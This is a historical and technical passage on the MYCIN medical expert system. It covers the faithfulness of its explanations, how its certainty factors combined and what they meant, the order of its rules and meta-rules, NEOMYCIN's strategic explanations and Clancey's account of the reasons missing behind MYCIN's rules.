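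Other rules went untried for different reasons. MYCIN had not used RULE178, which determines whether a culture came from a sterile source, because it had already concluded with certainty that the culture did. In another exchange, the user asks whether MYCIN found out about the patient's complete blood count. It had not, because only RULE109 needed the count. That rule helps to decide whether an organism is a contaminant, which MYCIN had never needed to do. A further question leads to RULE159, which would have used information about contamination but had failed at its first clause. MYCIN had recorded this failure but had to reconstruct the steps between it and the blood count.

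These reconstructions can be faithful even though they are made afterward. The inference engine had what its builders called a preview mechanism, which checked all of a rule's clauses before starting on the first and skipped the rule if any clause was already known to be false. If the question answerer applies the same test to RULE033 with the same facts, it should find the engine's real reason for skipping the rule.

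The facts must also be the ones the engine had at the time. Suppose MYCIN had skipped RULE033 early in the consultation to avoid circular reasoning, and the physician had given the organism's shape only later. A search at the end would find that clause 2 was false and might report this as the reason for skipping the rule, although it had played no part. The word "already" in MYCIN's answer is therefore a claim about timing, and checking it requires the question numbers in the history tree as well as the rule and the final facts.

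A correct reconstruction can also be incomplete. One false clause is enough to block a rule, so the program can stop checking clauses once it finds one. If RULE033 had another false clause, a physician who corrected the organism's shape would still not get the conclusion *Streptococcus*.

The first answer also doesn't correct the user's assumption that MYCIN had "ruled out" *Streptococcus*. It shows only that no rule had produced evidence for the organism, which is weaker than having evidence against it. By contrast, MYCIN had ruled out a round shape, because it was certain of a different one.

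### How certainty factors combined

MYCIN's explanations copied certainty factors from the rules, as in "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)". But the program multiplied a rule's certainty factor by the certainty of its premise before updating the certainty of the conclusion. The premise was only as certain as its weakest clause.

In the previous section's exchange about the hospital-acquired infection, the first WHY answer gave RULE037's certainty factor of .8 for Enterobacteriaceae, but the finding that the organism was facultative was only .8 certain. The rule could therefore contribute at most .8 × .8 = .64, and MYCIN described rules with a certainty factor of .6 as merely "suggestive". The answer quoted the rule correctly but overstated how strongly the rule would support its conclusion in this patient.

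When two rules supported the same conclusion, the program combined their contributions, x and y, with this formula:

combined certainty = x + y(1 − x)

When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN multiplied the second rule's contribution by the difference between 1 and the first, then added the result to the first. Contributions of .5 and .4, for example, give .5 + .4 × .5 = .7. The order makes no difference, and the total never passes 1. When a user asked how MYCIN knew that an organism was *E. coli*, MYCIN listed the running totals after each rule, which were .47, .55 and .74. To find how much the last rule had contributed, the user would have to solve .55 + y × .45 = .74, which gives about .42.

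MYCIN treated a finding as true only if its certainty exceeded .2. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the builders' book, explains that this threshold was a practical addition and not part of the theory of certainty factors. Without it, very weak evidence for one clause would have led the program to investigate the next, asking the physician more questions with almost no effect on the result. *Major Lessons from This Work* adds that a sick patient shows a little evidence of almost every disease, so the threshold also kept MYCIN from treating for nearly everything. The builders call the exact value arbitrary.

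The threshold could remove a diagnosis that had some support. Two rules that each give .1 for *Streptococcus* produce .1 + .1 × .9 = .19, which is below the threshold, so MYCIN drops *Streptococcus* from the possible causes. A third rule at .1 would raise the total to .271 and bring it back. Neither of the first two rules mentions the threshold, so printing both would not explain why *Streptococcus* was missing.

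Until about 1977, a single opposing rule could also push a well-supported conclusion below the threshold. MYCIN kept separate totals for and against a conclusion and subtracted the second from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the total in favour to .999, but one opposing rule at .8 would leave .199, just below the threshold. The builders found this counterintuitive, and it occasionally led to wrong conclusions. Van Melle changed the formula so that the program divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller total. The same evidence then gave .199/.2, or about .99. Explanations from before and after the change could therefore have listed the same rules and numbers but accompanied different diagnoses.

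### What the numbers meant

Certainty factors began as a way to record phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", which the medical experts used when they described their rules. The builders asked the experts how much more strongly they would believe a conclusion once they knew that the premise was true. A certainty factor was therefore meant to measure a change in belief. If P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence and P(h|e) is its probability afterwards, the original definition for favourable evidence was:

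certainty factor = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

A certainty factor is not a probability, though it is easy to mistake it for one. Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, gives an example in which the evidence raises one hypothesis from .8 to .9 and another from .2 to .8. The first gets a certainty factor of .1/.2 = .5 and the second gets .6/.8 = .75, so the less probable hypothesis has the higher number. MYCIN's builders replied that most organisms are unlikely before there is any evidence, and that for small starting probabilities the certainty factor is close to the final probability. This is reasonable for the identity of an organism but not for yes-or-no questions, where one answer must start with a probability of at least .5.

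The definition also didn't fit the way MYCIN combined the numbers. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, a 1986 paper by the Stanford researcher David Heckerman, showed this. Suppose a hypothesis starts with a probability of .4, and two pieces of evidence have certainty factors of .7 and −.5. Under the definition, the final probability is .41 if the favourable evidence is taken first and .76 if it is taken second. MYCIN's formula gives the same result in either order.

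Heckerman kept the formula and changed the definition. His later overview, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, uses the likelihood ratio λ, how many times as probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For favourable evidence, the certainty factor becomes (λ − 1)/λ. A value of .8 then means that the evidence is five times as probable if the hypothesis is true. Such evidence would raise a hypothesis's probability from 10% to about 36%, or from 50% to about 83%. The threshold of .2 corresponds to a ratio of 1.25. Two rules at .1 have ratios of about 1.11 each, which multiply to 1.23, just below the threshold.

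This gives "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" a precise meaning only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Heckerman showed that such independence is essentially impossible when there are more than two competing hypotheses, and MYCIN had 120 organisms on its list. In his 1986 paper, he also found no probabilistic meaning for the way MYCIN carried certainty along a chain of rules, although the later overview calls that method a close approximation. The experts had answered vague questions, such as how strongly the evidence confirmed the hypothesis, and had not been thinking of likelihood ratios.

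MYCIN's builders admit that most certainty factors mixed probability with costs and benefits. One rule suggested treating a burned patient for *Pseudomonas* but left out several other organisms that can infect burns. *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so the rules gave it extra weight to ensure that treatment covered it. Other rules applied only when there was already some evidence for *Pseudomonas*, and could then raise its number because of the danger of leaving it untreated. A certainty factor could also reflect doubt about the rule itself. A value of .2 might mean a fairly exact increase in probability, or that the expert was only 20% sure of any connection. *Major Lessons from This Work* concludes that certainty factors are better understood as "measures of importance" than as probabilities or strengths of belief.

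The threshold influenced some of the numbers too. In February 1976, the group argued by email about the meningitis rules Victor Yu was writing, many of which had certainty factors of .05, .1 or .15. According to Carli Scott's summary, Yu had adjusted various rules while looking for a scale that worked with the threshold and the combining formula. He then kept to that scale, and if MYCIN performed badly he looked for missing knowledge instead of changing the numbers. Clancey objected that he couldn't see how something could be evidence and still be too weak for the program to count as known. He suspected that Yu's small rules were fragments of larger ones. Yu answered that the premises were independent, and that keeping them separate covered subtle clinical situations the group would otherwise have missed.

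Clancey then wrote a memo using the example of whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast with a 20% chance of rain counts .1 towards rain, many clouds count .1, and summer counts −.9. The formula in use at the time combined these into −.71. But Clancey would have put the combination at .5, because clouds and a forecast of rain mean much more in summer, when he expects neither. Each number looks sensible on its own, and printing the three rules would not show that they shouldn't be combined. By the end of the memo, he had accepted that Yu's small rules might be *more* likely than others to be independent, and had come to see the problem as affecting all of MYCIN's rules.

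### Was "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" accurate?

The phrase "strongly suggestive evidence" accurately reported the number in the rule, which the program used in its calculations. The word "evidence" suited rules whose certainty factors came from published studies, such as those linking a patient's age to the cause of meningitis, but not rules that gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it was dangerous. A physician who read that there was strongly suggestive evidence for *Pseudomonas* would think the experts considered it more likely than they did. MYCIN used the same phrase for both kinds of rule, so the physician couldn't tell which kind was behind it.

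If a patient was already on a drug that worked against *Pseudomonas*, the physician might want to set aside the danger of missing it and consider only how likely it was. The single number didn't allow that. In van Melle's sample consultation, MYCIN gives a general warning that it will treat for organisms that are very likely or that, "although less likely", would significantly affect the choice of therapy. But the warning doesn't identify which organisms are on the list for which reason.

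The builders agreed that keeping probability and cost separate made sense in theory, but said the experts were unwilling or unable to supply that many numbers. They also argued that the exact values made little difference. In 1979, Clancey and Greg Cooper tested this by rounding every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale and rerunning the ten meningitis cases from the blinded evaluation. With five intervals, for example, the only positive values left were .2, .4, .6, .8 and 1.

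| Intervals between 0 and 1 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with different organisms | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Cases with a different treatment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The treatments were very stable. The builders thought this was probably because one drug often covers many organisms, so a different diagnosis may not change the prescription. They also pointed out that MYCIN's chains of rules were short and a single rule often determined a conclusion, so the numbers had little effect. The diagnoses were less stable, with different organisms in three of the ten cases at five intervals and in five of the ten at three. This partly supports Yu, who had insisted in 1976 that the meningitis rules were sensitive to their certainty factors.

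The experiment is good support for MYCIN's prescriptions, at least for meningitis, but weaker support for its explanations. Rounding the numbers doesn't separate evidence from danger. And if a rule could have had .7 instead of .8 without changing the result, the number in brackets suggested a precision that the reasoning didn't have. The builders found that experts needed no more than four or five degrees of strength, and MYCIN already had nearly enough words for them in "weakly suggestive", "suggestive", "strongly suggestive" and "definite".

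## Why one question came before another: strategy hidden in the rules

A physician who typed WHY learned which rule MYCIN was trying to apply when it asked its question, but not why it was trying that rule before others. At most points in a consultation, MYCIN had several rules left to try, and each could have led to a different question. Their order depended partly on how they happened to be numbered and partly on a plan that the rule writers followed but never wrote down.

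### Rule order and clause order

MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order. The numbers only reflected when people had entered the rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* calls this order "fixed, but completely arbitrary". Clancey reproduces part of a consultation there, in which MYCIN is looking for organisms that might be causing a patient's meningitis:

| Question | Topic | Rule that needed the answer |
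|---|---|---|
| 32 | Brain surgery | RULE511 |
| 33 | Crowded living conditions | RULE533 |
| 34 | Alcoholism | RULE535 |
| 35 | Infection acquired in hospital | RULE545 |
| 38 | Removal of the spleen | RULE559 |
| 39 | Burns | RULE578 |

The rule numbers increase with each row. Questions 34 and 38 are both relevant to pneumococcus, a common cause of meningitis, but MYCIN asked three questions on other topics between them. A physician who suspected pneumococcus would probably have asked about alcohol and the spleen together.

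The jumping about also had a less obvious cause. Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, points out that MYCIN had a single goal of finding the organisms to treat, with each organism as a possible answer. If the builders had made each organism a separate goal, the same inference engine would have finished with pneumococcus before moving on to the next. The medical content and the rule that WHY printed at each question would have stayed the same.

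Rule order mainly affected the conversation. It should seldom have changed the diagnosis, since MYCIN usually tried all the relevant rules and its formula for combining certainty factors gave the same total in any order.

Clause order was different, because the author of a rule chose it. By arranging the clauses, an author could control which goals MYCIN pursued and when. RULE535 concludes that there is evidence for pneumococcus (.3) or *E. coli* (.2) if five clauses are true, and only the last of them is evidence for either organism:

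| Clause of RULE535 | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| 1. The infection is meningitis | Settles the kind of infection first |
| 2. Only circumstantial evidence is available | Keeps the rule for patients whose laboratory samples show no organism |
| 3. The meningitis is bacterial | Narrows the kind of meningitis |
| 4. The patient is over 17 | Prevents a silly question |
| 5. The patient is an alcoholic | Is the evidence |

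Clancey called the first three clauses "context clauses" because they set the conditions under which the evidence is worth considering. About 40 rules began with the same three. *NEOMYCIN*, a paper by Clancey and Letsinger on a redesigned version of MYCIN, adds that each of these rules had a companion rule that gave the circumstantial evidence less weight when the patient also had laboratory evidence. The rule writers were following a general principle about how to combine the two kinds of evidence, but MYCIN contained only the resulting pairs of rules.

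The age clause is a screening clause that stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. Being over 17 doesn't make pneumococcus any more likely, but if a physician typed WHY at the alcohol question, MYCIN would list the patient's age among the facts already established, in the same form as the diagnosis of meningitis. The physician would have to work out alone that one clause was evidence, one prevented an inappropriate question and three kept the search in order.

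The position of the age clause mattered only if the physician hadn't yet entered the patient's age. MYCIN's preview mechanism skipped any rule with a clause known to be false, so if the physician had already entered an age of four, it would have rejected RULE535 wherever the clause appeared.

### A question-saving rule that looks like a diagnosis

MYCIN's authors could also write a separate rule to save questions. In another of Clancey's examples, question 23 is whether the patient is a compromised host, someone whose defences against infection are weak. The physician types WHY three times and gets three rules, which in shortened form are:

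1. RULE343: if the patient is not a compromised host, then it is definite (1.0) that the patient is not immunosuppressed.
2. RULE395: if the patient is not immunosuppressed, then it is definite (1.0) that the patient has not received corticosteroids, which are drugs that weaken the immune system.
3. RULE543: if the patient has bacterial meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then there is evidence for *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella* (.2) or *Pseudomonas* (.1).

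MYCIN needed information about corticosteroids only for RULE543. The other two rules made it ask a broad question about the immune system before a narrow one about corticosteroids. The physician answers no to the broad question, question 23, so MYCIN concludes that the patient has not received corticosteroids and never asks about them. The rules make MYCIN appear to infer a patient's medication from the state of the immune system, which would be strange when it could simply ask.

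Asking a wide question first saves questions only when its answer settles several narrow ones. In Clancey and Letsinger's sample case, RULE395 and RULE343 also come before a question about leukaemia. The physician answers that the patient *is* a compromised host, so neither rule can eliminate anything, and the program has to ask about leukaemia separately. Asking the wide question first therefore relies on the answer usually being no.

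MYCIN's three answers accurately report the inference steps, because the engine did go through these rules in this order, but they leave out the reason for doing so. The same gap appears after the consultation, when the user asks how MYCIN knew that the patient had not received corticosteroids. MYCIN replies that it used RULE395 and that the last question before the conclusion was number 23, but question 23 does not mention corticosteroids.

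MYCIN's rules handled screening questions inconsistently. Some rules about brain surgery began with a clause about surgery of any kind, so that MYCIN would ask the general question first. For heart surgery, a separate rule stated that a patient who has had no surgery has had no heart surgery. Both methods produce sensible questions, but neither records that heart surgery and brain surgery are kinds of surgery.

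### The plan inside the goal rule

Every consultation started from RULE092, which Clancey called the goal rule. It has the form of an inference, but its clauses are instructions:

1. Gather information about the patient's cultures and current treatment.
2. Determine whether the organisms growing in the cultures require treatment.
3. Consider circumstantial evidence for other organisms that the treatment should cover.

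If MYCIN has done all this, the rule's conclusion is to determine the best treatment. Swapping two of the rule's clauses would rearrange the whole consultation, even though the order of clauses in an ordinary logical "and" doesn't affect its truth.

Clancey worked out the rest of the plan by hanging the other rules from this one. Some rule about whether an organism was significant mentioned contamination, for example, so MYCIN had to try all its contamination rules before it could settle significance. By tracing such dependencies through the entire rule set, he found the order in which MYCIN settled its main goals:

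- *From the cultures:* whether there is an infection; whether it is in the blood, the bladder or the membranes around the brain; whether any cultures are contaminated; whether any show significant growth; and what the organism is.
- *From circumstantial evidence:* whether there is an infection; whether it is meningitis; whether the meningitis is bacterial; and which bacteria the treatment should cover.

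When MYCIN reached the circumstantial evidence, it already had the answers to the first two questions about it. Both halves of the plan move from the general to the specific, which Clancey calls top-down refinement. The plan is sensible and a physician might recognise it, but MYCIN contained no statement of it and couldn't have constructed one. Its rules didn't even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

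After separating this plan from the medical knowledge, Clancey (1983) reported in *The Advantages of Abstract Control Knowledge in Expert System Design* that MYCIN had needed backward chaining during history-taking for only two purposes, top-down refinement and screening. In the exchange about corticosteroids, the physician's WHY questions move up through three rules, but only one link, from corticosteroids to the three organisms, is medical evidence about the cause of the meningitis. The other links control the questions. MYCIN's WHY answers did show its control decisions in detail, but presented them as inferences.

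The order did affect the diagnosis for self-referencing rules, which mention in their premises the same thing they draw a conclusion about. RULE086, for example, applies if an organism's need for oxygen is unknown and the culture is more than two days old, and it suggests two kinds of organism that may be slow to appear. If MYCIN had tried this rule first, the need for oxygen would always have been unknown, and MYCIN would have applied the rule before it had the real evidence. MYCIN therefore tried self-referencing rules last. RULE086 reflects the general idea that if you see nothing, you should consider causes that don't show themselves, but the printed rule shows only this one case.

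### Davis's meta-rules

Randall Davis saw that a program might need to choose between rules, and he proposed writing the criteria for that choice as rules too. These meta-rules specify which other rules to use, or in what order. *Meta-Level Knowledge*, by Davis and Buchanan, gives four meta-rules for MYCIN. Before trying the list of rules for a goal, the engine checked for meta-rules attached to that goal and used them to shorten or reorder the list.

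When the infection was a pelvic abscess, METARULE002 gave suggestive evidence (.4) that MYCIN should try rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae before rules mentioning Gram-positive rods. Another meta-rule put self-referencing rules last. MYCIN found the rules each meta-rule applied to by searching the text of their premises, so nobody had to maintain a list of rule numbers. When meta-rules conflicted, MYCIN combined their certainty factors to decide which order had the most support.

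Davis and Buchanan preferred meta-rules to giving each rule a numerical priority. A priority of 6 instead of 5 puts one rule before another but leaves no record of the reason. With a meta-rule, the explanation system could answer questions about how MYCIN had decided the order, just as it answered questions about the diagnosis.

Clancey objected that meta-rules of this kind had the same fault as the ordinary rules. According to *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, METARULE002 leaves out the medical fact that Enterobacteriaceae cause pelvic infections more often than Gram-positive rods do, and the principle that a diagnostician should consider common causes first. A user who asked why MYCIN was trying the Enterobacteriaceae rules would learn that the patient had a pelvic abscess, which is true but doesn't explain much. Since other infections have other common causes, the builders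 would have had to write a similar meta-rule for each, all relying on the same principle without stating it.

The objection is fair, though METARULE002 is still an improvement on numerical order. It identifies a condition that changed the order of the rules, and somebody could check, dispute or edit that condition. But it explains only one decision about one disease. To learn the principle, a student would have to notice the pattern across many meta-rules.

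### A general strategy and a separate map of diseases

Clancey's solution was NEOMYCIN, which he and Letsinger described in 1981. It separated the kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's rules had mixed together. It put diseases in a taxonomy, a tree that records, for instance, that meningitis is a kind of infection and that bacterial meningitis is a kind of meningitis. It kept the links between findings and diseases in rules, and put the strategy in meta-rules that didn't mention medicine.

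Two of these meta-rules, which Clancey prints in his 1983 paper, replace much of what the MYCIN authors had done with clause order and screening:

| Meta-rule in NEOMYCIN | Facts it uses | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| If the current hypothesis has a more specific form that the program has not pursued, pursue it | Meningitis is a kind of infection; bacterial meningitis is a kind of meningitis | Context clauses that led from infection to meningitis to bacteria |
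| If a finding belongs to a general class, and the class is absent, conclude that the finding is absent | Brain surgery is a kind of surgery | Screening clauses and rules about surgery |

If someone adds a new kind of infection to the taxonomy, the first meta-rule will use it without having to be changed. In MYCIN, whoever wrote a new rule had to remember to begin it with the right clauses. CENTAUR, a medical program by the Stanford researcher Janice Aikins, was an intermediate case. Its diseases formed an explicit hierarchy, but each disease carried its own instruction to look for its subtypes, so the strategy of going from general to specific was still not written down anywhere.

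NEOMYCIN organised its meta-rules into tasks, such as testing a hypothesis or following up a new finding. A task ran its meta-rules, each of which could start another task, ask a question or apply a medical rule. By 1983 the program had 30 tasks and 74 meta-rules. It also kept a differential, a list of the diagnoses under consideration, and used it to choose many of its questions.

### How NEOMYCIN explained a question

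Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, gave NEOMYCIN its own WHY and HOW commands. They contrast two ways the program could explain why it asks whether a patient takes any medication. It could say only that it is trying to determine whether she takes penicillin, or it could add that it asks a general question before a specific one when possible. MYCIN's answers about the compromised host lacked this second kind of reason.

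The sample patient is Mary, a 42-year-old with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. Each answer to a WHY question gives the task the program is carrying out and the condition that made a meta-rule apply.

| Question | Task | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3. How severe is the headache? | Characterise the new data and develop the differential | Severity is a characteristic feature of headache |
| 4. Does Mary have a fever? | Decide whether she has an infection | Fever is strongly associated with infection |
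| 14. Has a biopsy ever shown granulomas (clumps of immune cells)? | Decide whether she has tuberculosis | Granulomas make tuberculosis more likely |
| 17. Has she been in hospital recently? | Round out the picture by looking generally into her medical history | Some helpful general questions remain |

The last question shows the clearest advance on MYCIN. It doesn't serve any particular hypothesis, so naming a rule and its conclusion would not have usefully explained it. HOW can also explain strategy. When the user asks how the program is developing the differential, it replies that it first categorised the problem, then asked specific questions to confirm and refine the possible diagnoses, and is now asking general questions to complete the information.

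A second WHY at question 3 moves up to the task of considering recent findings thoroughly, and a third moves up to gathering the patient's main complaints. The user can also type ABSTRACT to remove the medical details. The explanation about headache severity then becomes a general principle that the program can ask for a characteristic feature of whatever finding it is considering. The program would apply the same principle to a different symptom in a different patient.

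NEOMYCIN produced these answers from an audit trail, much as MYCIN had used its history tree. It recorded each task it started, each meta-rule that succeeded, and the diseases and findings involved, then inserted these into prewritten translations. WHY printed the premise of the meta-rule that had fired, and HOW printed the actions. The argument that these explanations were faithful is therefore the same as for MYCIN's rules, because the program explained the meta-rule it had executed.

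The wording was sometimes less exact. NEOMYCIN used the word "trigger" for a finding that made it add a disease to its differential. For users who had identified themselves as medical experts, the program replaced "triggers" with "is strongly associated with", as in the answer about fever. That is easier for a physician to understand, but it describes a medical association instead of how the program manages its list of possible diseases.

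The answers could also be tedious. When the user asks how the program is testing for tuberculosis, it lists eight steps, four of which are to give thorough consideration to any recent findings. Hasling and colleagues chose to show every task so that the explanations could help with debugging, and they put off working out how much detail each user needed.

A more serious problem was that meta-rules could explain only the control they carried out. Hasling and colleagues found that the program couldn't properly explain a decision made by an ordinary function, or a medical rule that set off a hidden chain of others. They therefore rewrote two old MYCIN functions, for acquiring data and for applying rules, as tasks and meta-rules. This improved the explanations, which better wording alone could not have done because the program had kept no record of those decisions.

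The NEOMYCIN paper offers little evidence on whether the program's explanations helped anyone. It reports in one sentence that trials showed users need to understand the medical concepts before they can appreciate explanations of strategy. It gives no number of participants, no comparison with MYCIN's explanations and no measure of learning. NEOMYCIN shows that a program can report its strategy accurately, but not that physicians or students benefited from the report.

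### What explained the order of the meta-rules?

NEOMYCIN's meta-rules had to run in some order too. Clancey admits in his 1983 paper that the reasons for this order were not explicit, and asks why the program should pursue the siblings of a hypothesis before its children. After finding evidence for bacterial meningitis, for example, NEOMYCIN would look at viral meningitis before considering particular bacteria. Somebody had chosen this order, and the program could follow it but not explain it. Hasling and colleagues list an explanation of this order as future work.

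The program marked the order of two meta-rules, for common causes and unusual causes, as strategically significant. But another group, which chose questions by their relation to a disease, ran in arbitrary order because Clancey had no theory of which relation should come first. A user who saw only the sequence could not have told whether an order was deliberate or arbitrary, and MYCIN's rules had caused the same problem.

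Adding another level of rules doesn't remove the problem. Davis's design allowed any number of levels of meta-rules, but the engine stopped looking for higher levels when it found none. No other rule explained the order in which the rules at the top level ran.

This matters less than it may seem to for a physician who asks why the program wants to know about surgery. "A general question comes first because it may save several specific ones" is a good answer, even if the physician can't ask for a reason behind every reason. It matters more to a programmer who wants to change the order and needs to know whether anything depends on it. If nothing does, "The rules run in this order because somebody entered them in this order" can be a complete explanation. MYCIN could have printed that sentence about its numbered rules, which would have been more informative than giving no explanation.

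Clause order is harder to judge because the rule author's plan was separate from the program's control. MYCIN asked about age before alcohol because the age clause came first, and it would have done so even if the author had ordered the clauses at random. Printing the author's reason for the order would have helped the physician understand RULE535, but it would have described a decision made before the program ran. In NEOMYCIN, the program executed the plan itself. One meta-rule ruled out specific findings when the general one was absent, and without it the program would have lost that way of avoiding questions. An explanation that cited this principle therefore described the program's own control.

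NEOMYCIN could not explain its ordering of siblings and children, just as MYCIN could not explain the order of its questions, though NEOMYCIN had about 75 general meta-rules to account for instead of hundreds of medical rules. Some of those reasons could probably have been written down. But Clancey points out that people may learn a procedure gradually from cases, until it works well without anyone having a theory of why. If the order of some meta-rules came from such experience, neither the program nor its designers' notes contained the explanation, and there would have been nothing to record in another level of rules.

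## The missing reasons behind the rules: Clancey's finding

MYCIN's rules left out the reasons each rule was medically correct, as well as the plan behind their order. In April 1975, three months after joining the project, Clancey wrote an essay called "Why is the Tetracycline rule so difficult to understand?" The rule kept MYCIN from prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct. He also wondered in what sense MYCIN could understand it.

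The answer takes four steps, which Clancey later set out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*:

| If | Then | What kind of step this is |
|---|---|---|
| A young child takes tetracycline | The drug binds in the growing bones (chelation) | Chemical |
| The drug binds in the growing bones | The permanent teeth discolour | Physical |
| The teeth discolour | The child has an undesirable change to the body | Social |
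| The drug causes an undesirable change | The physician should not prescribe it | A judgment about treatment |

The rule contains only the two ends of this chain, the child's age and the ban on the drug. MYCIN had no information about bones or teeth, so at most it could report that it had ruled out tetracycline because the patient was four.

### Teaching students from MYCIN's rules

The puzzle became a practical problem when Clancey tried to teach medical students from the rules. Shortliffe had suggested a tutoring program in 1974, and it became Clancey's doctoral project. The program, GUIDON, was running by early 1979 and used about 450 of MYCIN's rules.

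MYCIN could already teach a little, because students could type WHY and HOW. But Clancey, in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, calls it a passive teacher. A student would have to ask about everything to discover all its lines of reasoning, and MYCIN gave everyone the same answers. In the tutoring program GUIDON, the student played the consultant. GUIDON described a patient whose case MYCIN had already solved, and the student asked for more facts and proposed diagnoses. GUIDON compared these with MYCIN's questions and conclusions, then used a separate set of tutoring rules to choose its reply.

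In one sample session, the student suspects pneumococcus, *Pseudomonas* and *Neisseria*. GUIDON replies that the patient's age is evidence for pneumococcus and that a serious burn is good reason to suspect *Pseudomonas*. The age also points to *Neisseria*, but the student agrees that other facts, such as the infection starting in hospital, count against it. GUIDON then asks which facts suggest *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, which the student had missed. When the student asks for help, GUIDON lists some facts to choose from. A white blood cell count below 2.5 thousand is a correct choice because one of MYCIN's rules links it to both organisms, but nothing in that rule would help the student see what white blood cells have to do with *E. coli*.

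GUIDON could also reject a good answer. In a session that Clancey later called pivotal, the student proposes *Neisseria* and gives the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replies that the age is not evidence for this conclusion. Yet MYCIN had a rule linking ages from 15 to 55 to *Neisseria*, apparently the same rule that GUIDON had relied on in the session about the burned patient. This time MYCIN had not yet established the rule's other clauses, so it had drawn no conclusion from the rule. GUIDON could not distinguish the age, which was the evidence, from the other clauses, which only set the conditions for considering it. RULE535, the alcoholism rule, lists age in the same form, although age is only a screening clause there.

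Clancey had expected to reuse MYCIN's explanation system with little trouble. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, he writes that it was "completely surprising" how little the system could accomplish for a student. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that MYCIN's builders had also assumed that knowledge good enough for solving problems would be good enough for teaching, and that this turned out to be false. Students found it hard to remember rules without the ideas that connected them. Clancey's evidence for this comes mainly from a close study of the rules and from dialogues like these, not from measurements of what students learned.

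### Four kinds of reason

To supply the missing reasons, Clancey had to work out what would count as a reason for each rule. He found four kinds of justification:

| Kind | What makes the rule correct | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Members of a class share certain properties | A Gram-negative rod that can't grow in oxygen may be *Bacteroides* (.6) |
| Cause | One condition leads to another | Corticosteroids make a patient more open to certain infections |
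| World fact | Everyday knowledge about people and society | A male patient is not pregnant |
| Domain fact | The definition of a medical term | A drug that the patient swallowed but absorbed poorly was not "administered adequately" |

World facts can be less obvious than the one about pregnancy. For example, a young man may be a military recruit, and recruits live in crowded quarters where disease spreads easily.

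Clancey thought that stating the property, definition or everyday fact behind a rule was usually enough to explain it. Causal rules needed more, because the reader has to see how one condition leads to the other, and sometimes physicians don't know this themselves. Clancey borrowed a distinction from the researchers Szolovits and Pauker between well-understood mechanisms, complications and bare correlations. With a complication, physicians know which condition leads to which, but not exactly when or how. Most of MYCIN's causal rules described complications. Some of what the rules lacked was therefore missing from medical knowledge too, so no explanation program could have supplied it.

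MYCIN stored every kind of rule in the same form. *Major Lessons from This Work* lists very different facts that could all have become if-then rules. One hospital may happen to have seen proportionally more *E. coli* infections in left-handed patients. Streptomycin can cause deafness. All *E. coli* are Gram-negative rods by definition. A physician who saw only an if-then statement with a number attached could not have told from its form whether it described a coincidence, a cause or a definition.

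### Why a low white count points to *E. coli*

The rule about white blood cells is a good example of how much a causal rule could omit. In shortened form, if a complete blood count is available and the white count is below 2.5, the bacteria causing the infection may be *E. coli* (.75), *Pseudomonas* (.5) or *Klebsiella* (.5). Clancey called it the leukopenia rule, after the medical word for a shortage of white blood cells, and expanded it into six links:

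| From | To | Type of link |
|---|---|---|
| White count below 2.5 | Leukopenia | The number is evidence of the condition |
| Leukopenia | Immunosuppression | Physicians treat leukopenia both as a cause and as a kind of immunosuppression |
| Immunosuppression | Compromised host | One is a kind of the other |
| Compromised host | Infection by organisms already in the body | Cause |
| Organisms already in the body | Gram-negative rods and Enterobacteriaceae | Part of a larger group |
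| Gram-negative rods and Enterobacteriaceae | *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella* | Members of the group |

Only the link from a compromised host to an infection is clearly causal. Most of the others move between general and specific categories. Clancey argued that a reader needs to connect the white blood cell count to a general idea of infection before going into finer physical detail, such as how white blood cells destroy bacteria. The general idea is that the patient's defences are down, so bacteria that normally live in the body can attack it.

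The expanded chain also connects rules that MYCIN kept apart. The steroids rule, RULE543, lists the same three organisms as the leukopenia rule. Corticosteroids suppress the immune system, so the steroids rule joins the chain at immunosuppression and shares every later link. A student who knows the chain can remember one pattern instead of two lists. MYCIN had no concept of leukopenia and no record that the two lists matched for a reason.

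Even a table of numbers could have a simple idea behind it. RULE500 gives five ranges for the amount of protein in the spinal fluid, each with its own certainty factors for bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. An expert summarised the table for Clancey: a value below 40 suggests viral meningitis, and one above 100 suggests the other three. More generally, the expert associated low protein with an acute process and high protein with a severe or long-term one. The most general reason was that an infection in the membranes around the brain stimulates protein production. A physician would need to know this before revising the table, but MYCIN could only print the numbers.

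### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey placed such reasons in a framework with three parts, which he called strategy, structure and support. For the steroids rule, they fit together like this:

| Part | Content for the steroids rule |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Look for factors that widen the list of possible diagnoses |
| Structure | Steroid treatment is one of the things that make a patient a compromised host, and compromised hosts with bacterial meningitis may have unusual organisms |
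| The rule itself | If the patient takes steroids, suspect Gram-negative rods |
| Support | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

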